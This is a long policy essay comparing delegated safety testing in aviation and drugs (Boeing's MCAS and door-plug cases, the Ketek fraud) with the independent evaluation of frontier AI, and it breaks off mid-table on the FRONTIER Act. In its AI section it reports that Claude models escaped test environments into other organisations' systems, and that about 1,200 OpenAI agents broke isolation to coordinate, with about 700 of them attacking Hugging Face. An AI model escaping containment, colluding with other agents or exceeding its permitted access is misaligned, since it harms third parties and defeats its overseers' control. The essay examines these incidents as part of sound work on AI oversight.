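The limit on delegating critical design features would have made the biggest difference to MCAS, but only if the FAA had recognised MCAS as critical, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classified it that way. The FAA has tried to address this with technical advisory boards of specialists independent of the project, who review the whole design and identify new features whose failure could be catastrophic. Such a board might have combined what the three FAA offices each knew about MCAS, but only if Boeing had told it about the redesign.

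The statute bars the FAA from letting the company approve unit members. Congress also told the FAA to set minimum qualifications and check existing unit members against them. Under a small exception in the U.S. Code, the FAA may let a company with suitable safeguards use a new unit member for up to 30 days while the agency considers the application.

The ban on interference is narrow. The U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as harassment or threats, or as giving unit members other duties that conflict with their FAA work. This clearly covers a manager who shouts at an engineer for refusing to sign, but it may not cover one who quietly gives that engineer a smaller pay rise, and it would be hard to prove why the rise was small. The fines also apply only to supervisors, so a colleague who pressures an engineer can escape them.

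A unit member has to report interference to an office in the company, which investigates and then reports to the FAA. An engineer who already fears retaliation may not trust this process, so the right to talk to FAA staff directly is important. The FAA advisers at the largest manufacturers are also important, because an engineer is more likely to confide in an adviser he or she talks to every week than in an unfamiliar government office.

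The rule on response times applies only after the FAA issues regulations on the subject. Other work has also moved slowly. The DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations after its 2021 audit and still lists two as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

### The expert panel

Congress also ordered an independent review of companies that design and build airliners under an ODA. The U.S. Code sets out a panel of 24 people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other ODA holders, along with two independent engineers and a lawyer. A finding needed the support of ten members to go into the report, and a recommendation needed 18. The panel could enter Boeing's premises, read its unredacted records and interview its staff. The statute gave the FAA 30 days to convene the panel, but the agency did not name the members until January 2023, about two years late.

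The panel issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many employees did not understand the company's new safety procedures, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

The panel's conclusion about unit members was more mixed. Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising the management of its ODA unit. But managers could still retaliate through engineers' pay and their furlough ranking, which determines who has to stop work first when the company cuts back. The statutory definition of interference handles these subtle methods badly. They are also hard to remove while the company employs the engineers, though it could let people outside the aircraft programme, or even the FAA, review decisions about their pay.

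### The door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets. When they closed it, they left out the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody had made the required record of the work.

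This was a production failure, unlike the design failure of MCAS. The approved design included the bolts that would have kept the plug in place, so the unit members who judge designs could have done their work perfectly and the accident could still have happened. Besides the type certificate for the design, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

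By the FAA's own account, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) instead reports that the FAA revoked this power after the Alaska Airlines accident. The Alaska Airlines aircraft was new in 2023, so the FAA would have issued its certificate, but an inspector can't easily see missing bolts behind the cabin wall of a finished airliner.

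After the accident, the FAA capped production of the MAX and watched the factories more closely. The safety board partly blamed the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* judged those processes "not effective".

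In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned production quality. The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. If the FAA is right, this happened more than two years after Congress had banned interference, but the unit member had judged the aircraft correctly and the FAA had detected the pressure.

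### Returning Boeing's powers

Boeing kept its ODA throughout this period, while the FAA took back particular functions. This avoided the disruption of suspending the whole authorisation. The main decisions were these:

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for the 787; renews the ODA for three years, although Boeing had asked for five |
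| June 1, 2025 | Renews the ODA for three more years |
| September 29, 2025 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks |
| July 20, 2026 | Lets Boeing issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

Before the 2025 renewal, the FAA looked at whether Boeing had policies against interference and whether its ODA unit could audit itself, follow up the results and complete projects independently. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* quotes the agency as seeing improvements in "most areas", which implies that some had not improved. It also reports that the FAA fined Boeing $1.2 million in 2021 for structuring its ODA unit improperly and pressuring the unit's members.

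The FAA gave two main reasons for letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. First, the FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had found comparable production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the agency did. Second, the agency had explained in *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates* (FAA, 2025) that sharing the task would let more inspectors watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check whether employees could report problems without fear.

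The argument about inspectors is strong, and the door-plug accident supports it. An inspector on the factory floor has at least some chance of seeing workers close a panel without its bolts. But the benefit depends on the FAA using the time well, and the inspector general had found its production oversight ineffective less than two years earlier. After that audit, the office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, who then chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, warned of a return to the permissive policies under which Boeing had sold flawed aircraft.

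Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors made a more basic objection in 2017. In a report quoted by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, they argued that it contradicts human nature to expect a company with large sums at stake to always make the right findings. They also objected to replacing early FAA involvement with later audits, which they said would probably miss unsafe features. The unions were writing about aircraft design. The FAA now promises this kind of early involvement on the factory floor, but their point about the company's incentives still applies to the person who signs the certificate.

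Alternating weeks was a sensible test of Boeing's unit. It resembled an experiment, since the same factories produced the aircraft in both sets of weeks. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching, so the results may not show how its staff will behave when the FAA watches less closely. The FAA also gave no figures for its findings.

The comparison is better at detecting common faults than rare ones. Suppose that one aircraft in 500 leaves the factory with a fault as serious as the missing bolts, and that Boeing and the FAA each certify 200 aircraft. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that none of the 400 has such a fault is

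(1 − 1/500)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

There would be a 45 percent chance that neither side had a serious fault to find, so the two records could look equally good even if one side was much less careful. The FAA could learn more by randomly selecting some Boeing-certified aircraft, without warning, and having its own inspectors examine them again before delivery. The inspectors would have to open a few panels, because the bolts missed the first time can't be seen from the outside.

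## Holding someone responsible when a delegated test is wrong

Suppose the splice plate under the airliner's cabin floor fails in flight and injures several passengers. The airline chose the repair, a consultant DER approved the data, and the FAA had authorised the DER. Under American law, the passengers would probably recover money from a company, but they would be less likely to recover much from an individual engineer and very unlikely to recover anything from the government.

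### The company

A regulated company generally can't escape responsibility by blaming the people who checked its work. The Supreme Court has said that in aircraft certification, manufacturers and operators must make sure an aircraft meets the rules, while the FAA polices compliance. Drug sponsors similarly remain responsible for the data they submit, even if a CRO produced the data.

Boeing once cited delegation as grounds for moving lawsuits over a crash from state to federal court. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and hit a seawall. Three passengers died. Investigators mainly blamed the pilots, but some passengers sued Boeing in Illinois state courts, arguing that the aircraft's automatic controls and low-speed warning had contributed to the pilots' errors. According to the trial court's opinion in *Junhong v. Boeing*, Boeing employees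 acting as FAA delegates had approved the aircraft as safe. Boeing argued that it had therefore been "acting under" a federal agency, which would have entitled it to the move.

The appeals court disagreed. In *Lu Junhong v. The Boeing Company*, Easterbrook (2015) reasoned that every regulated company must check its own compliance, and that certifying the result doesn't make it part of the government. Taxpayers certify their own returns, which lets the tax authority employ fewer people, but that doesn't make them federal officers. Boeing argued that Congress had expressly allowed the FAA to transfer this work to manufacturers, but Easterbrook answered that Boeing could only certify compliance with the rules, not write them, and that the FAA or a court could still review the design and disagree.

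The comparison with taxpayers is a little unfair to Boeing, because unit members, unlike taxpayers, sign in the government's name. A 1996 appeals decision had supported Boeing's position, and Winstead, a law firm, noted that the government's lawyers had cited FAA designees to the Supreme Court as an example of real delegation. But another appeals court later sided with Easterbrook in a case about a helicopter manufacturer. The Boeing ruling decided only which court should hear the claims, and Boeing got its federal court anyway, on the separate ground that the accident had begun over water. In practice, the ruling means that a manufacturer can't easily present its own engineers' signatures as acts of the government.

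FAA approval isn't a complete defence against a lawsuit over a design either. Jones Day (2016) describes an appeals court ruling that type certification does not, in general, free a manufacturer from state standards of care. The court was not persuaded by the FAA's argument that its rules were meant to set federal standards for such lawsuits.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing settled nearly all the families' claims. It had also admitted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, as the Miami Herald reported, so the jury in the case of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American passenger, only had to decide how much it should pay. The main verdicts were:

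- more than $28 million in November 2025 for the family of Shikha Garg, or about $35.8 million with interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025)
- $49.5 million in May 2026 for Stumo's family, reported by Yamat (2026)
- $29 million in August 2026 for the family of a United Nations engineer, reported in Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*

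These sums compensate families for their losses. Stumo's family also wanted punitive damages from Boeing executives and suppliers. The court dismissed those claims, and the family said it would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026).

### How the criminal case against Boeing ended

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, agreeing to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct but did not plead guilty. The $2.5 billion settlement included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and about $1.7 billion for airlines. Michigan Public (2021) pointed out that a conviction would have barred Boeing,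 a large defence contractor, from future government contracts.

The three-year agreement was due to end on January 7, 2024, two days after the door-plug accident, a lawyer for the families wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. That May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms in December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

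A financial filing by Boeing sets out what the company owed under the new agreement, beyond what it had paid in 2021:

| | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Further criminal penalty | 243.6 |
| Further compensation for victims' families | 444.5 |
| Spending on Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality | 455.0 |
| Total | 1,143.1 |

About 40 percent of the total is therefore money that Boeing spends on itself, which is an odd punishment, though some of that spending may well prevent accidents.

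O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although The Spokesman-Review quotes him as agreeing with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He noted that the government had earlier wanted a guilty plea and an independent monitor, but now accepted a consultant chosen by Boeing. The government argued that Boeing had improved and that the FAA was watching it more closely.

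Some families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the court held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that it had no power in such a case to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. In May, it refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Prosecutors can bring the charge back if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

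Boeing has therefore paid a great deal of money but has not been convicted. The ban on government contracts may be part of the reason. Officials have reason to avoid the ban, and the company's lawyers know that, because it would hurt so many other people, as would suspending a large manufacturer's ODA.

### The trial of the chief technical pilot

Mark Forkner, who had been the MAX's chief technical pilot, was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the aircraft. According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, he made sure that simulators behaved like the aircraft and recommended to the FAA what training pilots needed and what their manuals should contain. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that decided on pilot training and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

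In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth took less than two hours to acquit a former Boeing test pilot of all four counts of wire fraud. His defence was that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes that made MCAS more powerful, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. Koenig's (2022) *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that his lawyers also called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame. The magazine *Flying* quotes a juror who saw the affair as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

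Boeing admitted responsibility for misleading the FAA as part of a bargain. To convict Forkner, the only person tried for it, a jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that he had intended to deceive, and it acquitted him. An employee can't conceal a fact he doesn't know. If one group at a company redesigns the software and another describes it to the regulator, prosecutors may be unable to find anyone who both knew the truth and hid it.

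Ending a DER's designation is a much milder penalty than prison, but the FAA can use it without proving intent.

### Ketek: a warning that stayed with the sponsor

In one drug trial, by contrast, prosecutors convicted an individual but did not charge the companies involved. Aventis, the maker of the antibiotic Ketek, ran a safety study of about 24,000 patients after the FDA asked for more evidence. It hired the CRO PPD to help monitor the participating doctors. Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled about 400 patients, more than anyone else, and received $400 for each.

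Ann Marie Cisneros, who worked for PPD, visited the practice in early 2002. She told a House subcommittee in 2008 that she had been suspicious before she arrived, because the doctor had enrolled about 1 percent of the town's adults and none had dropped out. At the practice she found consent forms that someone other than the patient seemed to have initialled or dated. The records also showed patients enrolling within minutes of one another, sometimes when the office was closed.

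Cisneros reported this to PPD's head of quality assurance, copied in Aventis staff, and discussed it with both companies on a call. Aventis kept the doctor's data in the study and submitted it to the FDA without a warning. Aventis later said it had not recognised the problems as fraud, but Cisneros testified that both companies had known.

FDA inspectors discovered the problems independently in late 2002. The agency still presented the study to its outside advisers in January 2003 without telling them the data were in doubt. It approved Ketek in 2004, saying it had relied on other evidence. In 2007, after reports of severe liver damage, it withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

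Kirkman Campbell pleaded guilty to mail fraud and received a 57-month prison sentence. Aventis was legally a victim in that case because the doctor had taken its money for invented patients. The FDA sent the company a warning letter in 2007 over its monitoring of the study. Prosecutors charged neither Aventis nor PPD.

Kirkman Campbell deserved her punishment, but punishing her did not address the months in which two companies had evidence of false data and the regulator did not. Cisneros did what a monitor should do, but her report went to her employer and its customer, the company that wanted the drug approved. A rule requiring CROs to report suspected fabrication directly to the FDA would have dealt with this, although it might make sponsors reluctant to hire the most conscientious CROs.

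### Suing the government

People can sue the United States for its employees' negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the Act has a large exception for "discretionary" functions. The leading case on aircraft certification, *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), arose from a 1973 lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, in which 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the victims' families argued that the lavatory's waste bin did not meet fire-safety rules and that the government had negligently certified the aircraft. The Supreme Court decided the case together with one about a small aircraft whose petrol-burning cabin heater had caught fire near Las Vegas.

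Nothing in the record showed that the government or its representatives had ever inspected the bin or the heater. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the government. The FAA relied on spot checks because it had fewer than 400 engineers, while one manufacturer estimated that a new wide-body aircraft involved about 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports. In the Court's view, how much to check was a policy choice about safety, staff and money that judges should not second-guess in lawsuits. The employees who did the spot checks made similar choices about how far to trust each manufacturer, so the exception covered them too.

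The ruling makes some sense, because if the government had to pay whenever an unchecked part failed, it would become the insurer of every aircraft it certified. But it also means that an agency can delegate too much for years without answering for it in court. Rice (1985) complained in *United States v. Varig* that the opinion had further confused how the exception applies to negligent inspections.

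The Court limited the exception four years later. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of oral polio vaccine in 1979, and he caught polio from it and was left almost completely paralysed. His family argued that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that the manufacturer had to submit. The government replied that the exception protected everything a regulator does. Writing for a unanimous Court, Marshall (1988), in *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S*, rejected that argument and set out two steps:

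1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific action, the employee had no discretion for the exception to protect.
2. If there was a choice, did it involve the kind of public-policy judgment that Congress wanted to protect?

Officials had no choice about whether to obtain the safety data, so the family could sue over their alleged failure to obtain it. If officials had instead received the data and wrongly concluded that the vaccine met the standards, the family's right to sue would depend on whether that conclusion involved a policy judgment. The family could also sue over the allegation that the FDA had a policy of testing every batch and blocking unsafe ones, but had knowingly released a bad batch. The Court assumed for this ruling that the allegations were true, and decided only that the case could continue, not that the government was liable.

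The same test might apply to the 2020 requirement that the FAA validate assumptions about pilots before delegating critical findings. If the agency skipped the validation, families could argue that it had broken a mandatory duty, as in *Berkovitz*. If it did the validation badly, the government would probably say that its engineers had used their judgment, as in *Varig*. One drawback of the test is that an agency becomes easier to sue when it writes its own strict procedures, so its lawyers have some reason to keep them vague.

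### Are designees government employees?

The government might still have to pay for a designee's mistake if the designee counted as its employee. *Leone v. United States* (Altimari, 1990) dealt with doctors the FAA had designated to certify pilots as fit to fly. Irwin Small, a private pilot, had a heart attack in the air, and everyone on board died in the crash. Two of these doctors had examined him, most recently three months before the crash, and the passengers' families said the doctors had been negligent. Small had illegally concealed his heart disease from the doctors.

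The trial court considered the doctors government employees, but the appeals court held that they were independent contractors, even though they carried FAA identification cards. The FAA gave them detailed instructions, evaluated them and called them its representatives, but it did not supervise their daily work. They used their own offices and equipment, chose how many pilots to see, set their own fees and took payment from the applicants.

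A consultant DER looks much like the doctors on most of these points. A company DER or unit member earns a salary, but the manufacturer pays it, and the manufacturer's managers direct the engineer's daily work. Courts would therefore probably treat engineers as they treated the doctors, although *Leone* concerned only doctors.

Together, *Lu Junhong* and *Leone* leave private parties to bear the consequences of a designee's mistake. A manufacturer can't claim to be the government just because its engineers sign for the FAA, nor does their signing alone make the government liable. Otherwise, taxpayers would pay for mistakes by the manufacturer's employees, though the rule may seem inconsistent when the signature counts as the FAA's own finding. *Leone* did not stop the families from suing the doctors. A law giving testers immunity, an idea also raised for AI evaluators, would prevent such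 suits.

### Comparing the sanctions

| Sanction | Who suffers it | What someone has to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of designation | The DER or ODA holder | Any reason the FAA considers appropriate | Too disruptive to use easily against a large manufacturer |
| Rejected data | The sponsor, and the CRO through lost business | That the data are unreliable | Also hurts sponsors who acted honestly |
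| Disqualification of an animal-testing laboratory | The laboratory | Broken rules, invalid studies and no adequate milder measure | No equivalent for most generic-drug studies in people |
| Regulatory fine | The company, or in some cases a supervisor | A violation of a specific rule | Often small beside the money at stake |
| Prosecution | A company or an individual | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Intent is hard to prove when knowledge is scattered |
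| Civil damages | Usually the company | Legal responsibility for a particular injury | Nothing happens until someone is hurt |

A large penalty can still be too small to deter concealment. Boeing's criminal penalty in 2021 was within the range of what a simulator-training requirement could have cost it under the Southwest contract alone. If Boeing had a 50 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty was about $122 million, well below that range. Compensation and lost business cost Boeing far more than the penalty, but mostly because two aircraft had crashed, and the same concealment without a crash might have cost it nothing.

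Civil damages work better for aircraft than for medicines. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the cause to a part or a piece of software. The harm from a weak blood-pressure tablet is hard to notice, and nobody could say whether the missing ingredient caused a particular patient's stroke. The FDA's power to reject data therefore has to provide much of the accountability for drugs that lawsuits provide in aviation.

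The most useful sanctions are probably those a regulator can apply early and in small amounts. The FAA did this when it took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates and left the rest of the ODA alone. It did not have to prove a crime or wait for a lawsuit, and it could return the power later.

### Does delegation let everyone blame someone else?

Critics of delegation worry that when several bodies share the work, each can blame another. The cases above give this some support. Forkner's lawyers blamed Boeing's engineers, Boeing's managers and the FAA. Boeing could say that its assumption about pilots' reactions came from FAA guidance, and the FAA could say that the office supervising Boeing's ODA hadn't heard about the redesign. In the Ketek study, Aventis said that it had not understood what PPD, the company it had hired, told it.

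Defenders reply that the company remains responsible for its product whoever tests it, so sharing the testing doesn't divide the responsibility. This is largely true of compensation. Boeing could not pass the families' claims on to the FAA or to its unit members, and it eventually accepted liability. An injured person needs only one defendant who is liable and can afford to pay. Relying on the company would work less well if it were small, because a single accident could bankrupt it and leave it unable to compensate anyone.

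The reply is much weaker on punishment and prevention. Aventis was responsible for its study throughout, yet the only person who went to prison was a doctor who had cheated the company. Boeing's responsibility for the 737 MAX was never in doubt, but nobody sent the simulator result to the FAA. Making a company liable gives its owners a reason to care about safety, but it doesn't establish where an employee should report a problem.

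A DER can be responsible for making an honest finding, and a CRO for reporting what it measured, without reducing the manufacturer's or sponsor's responsibility for the whole product. These added duties mean little unless the records show who knew what and when, which is why the written transfer of a sponsor's duties and the signature on a compliance form matter. A tester's direct report to the regulator would serve the same purpose, because neither the company nor the agency could easily claim afterwards that it hadn't been told.

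## Who evaluates frontier AI systems and what the law asks of them

AI evaluators, outside bodies that test a model or examine its developer's safety practices, seldom report directly to a government. They usually work at the developer's invitation and on its terms. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do most of the testing themselves. Illinois will soon require outside audits, while California and the White House have preferred voluntary schemes. A bill in Congress would go further by licensing evaluators and requiring them to report to the Commerce Department.

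### How developers, outsiders and governments test models

A developer tests a new model partly by trying to get it to do harm. Staff might ask it for help with a biological weapon, or give it a deliberately weak computer system to break into. They also look for signs that it deceives the people in charge of it. They then compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, which explains how the company will manage severe risks. Based on that comparison, the company releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back. The developer therefore produces the evidence, judges it and makes the decision. The FAA and the FDA keep these three jobs at least partly separate.

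Testing AI can also cause damage. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Outsiders have few ways to find out about incidents that a developer misses or does not disclose.

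METR, a nonprofit research organisation that relies largely on donations, is among the best-known evaluators. In June 2026 it published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This is much more access than an ordinary customer gets. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR disclosed in a note on its independence.

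Approval by the tested company matters more when the results are open to interpretation. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how it analysed the model's attempts, so two honest evaluators could have published different figures.

Some evaluation already covers models that the public can't use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR was studying the risks from developers' internal use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. A test before public release would come too late for these risks, because staff may already have been using the model for months.

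Commercial audit firms offer a service closer to checking a company's accounts. For example, a body representing American accountants now runs a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. The client normally pays, so these firms have the same ordinary conflict of interest as a consultant DER or a CRO.

Governments also test models. The agency mainly responsible in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and in Britain it is the AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs fees from developers. They still depend on developers for early access, because no law requires companies to hand over unreleased models.

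An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 left this arrangement voluntary. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts.

Officials finished a framework for these reviews by the August 1 deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that leading developers had not seen the details before a briefing, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish them. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to release the document, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They have a good point, because if the whole procedure is secret, outsiders can't tell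 what it means for a model to have gone through it. A government might still reasonably keep individual test questions secret, since developers could train models to answer them.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to study how the agents had behaved and why.

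METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms:

- **People and time.** Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract, spent six days at OpenAI's premises.
- **Money.** METR took no fee, but it used free credits from OpenAI, worth roughly $400,000, to run AI models during the inquiry.
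- **Scope.** OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine. The inquiry left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.
- **Publication.** METR was free to describe the scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

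The credits were so large because METR had far more material than three people could read. It received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. METR therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as "often-unreliable". Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI thus supplied the evidence, the model that analysed it and the credits to run that model.

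Refusing a fee removes one common reason for leniency, but METR still has a conflict of interest. It acknowledged in a footnote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It was also aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its main conclusions.

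One commenter on the LessWrong forum complained under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* that METR had no access to the model responsible for 95 percent of the activity. They added that using a related model to read the transcripts would fail badly if such models were really conspiring. Another commenter agreed that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice after their first access proved inadequate.

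METR's account supports that reply. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back once to clear up questions about the data and again to provide a fuller set of transcripts, after METR had criticised the gaps. METR wrote that, apart from the removals its report points out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A company trying to hide what had happened would probably have behaved differently.

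The dependence probably limited METR's questions more than it distorted its answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI had excluded its planned remedies from METR's inquiry, and METR could not overrule that decision because it had no legal right of access.

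### State measures and the European code

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, goes further than any other state law by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they rely more on the developer's own account.

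A yearly audit is better for checking a company's procedures than its products. Developers now release new models every few months, so the public may have used several of them before an annual audit takes place. The audit can still show whether the company follows its own rules, which would be useful to know before the next release.

California's SB 813 concerns the evaluators themselves. According to Stan, the bill requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations (IVOs) by January 1, 2028. An IVO is an AI evaluator or auditor that a government licenses or designates. The legislature finished work on the bill on August 30, 2026, when the Assembly accepted the final amendments. The scheme is voluntary. Developers might hire a certified IVO to reassure customers or insurers, but those with something to hide have less reason to do so.

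A separate California measure, AB 1405, provides for a registry of AI auditors. Registration is a weaker control than certification because a registry can show who does the work without showing whether they do it well. The same is true of the yearly notice that generic-drug sites send to the FDA.

Virginia has chosen a study and Connecticut a pilot. The pilot could answer more of the practical questions, such as how many qualified evaluators apply and how much developers let them see.

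The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and reduce their risks. The European Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test these models.

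The company chooses these evaluators. It does not need them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is realistic, because there are few qualified evaluators, but it could leave the models that are hardest to test without any outside test.

The Commission's AI Office receives the results as part of the company's report on the model. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and in serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. The Commission therefore has recourse against an uncooperative company that METR lacked at OpenAI.

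### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) As Mascellino describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep the model from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
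2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large listed companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, but securities law backs their financial audits, while the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

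The people involved disagreed about how much the pact achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

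Auditors have criticised the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks, and still keep its promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent check on the quality of assessments.

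Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Both pieces come from the audit industry, and Desai's firm, Schellman, sells the kind of AI assessment that stricter rules would favour. Their criticism is still right, because calling an assessment "independent" means little if each company defines the term itself.

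### The FRONTIER Act: which developers it covers

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would replace this discretion with a licensing system. Its sponsors took it from a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with three Democrats and two other Republicans. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees that day. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

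The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sorts their developers by size, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
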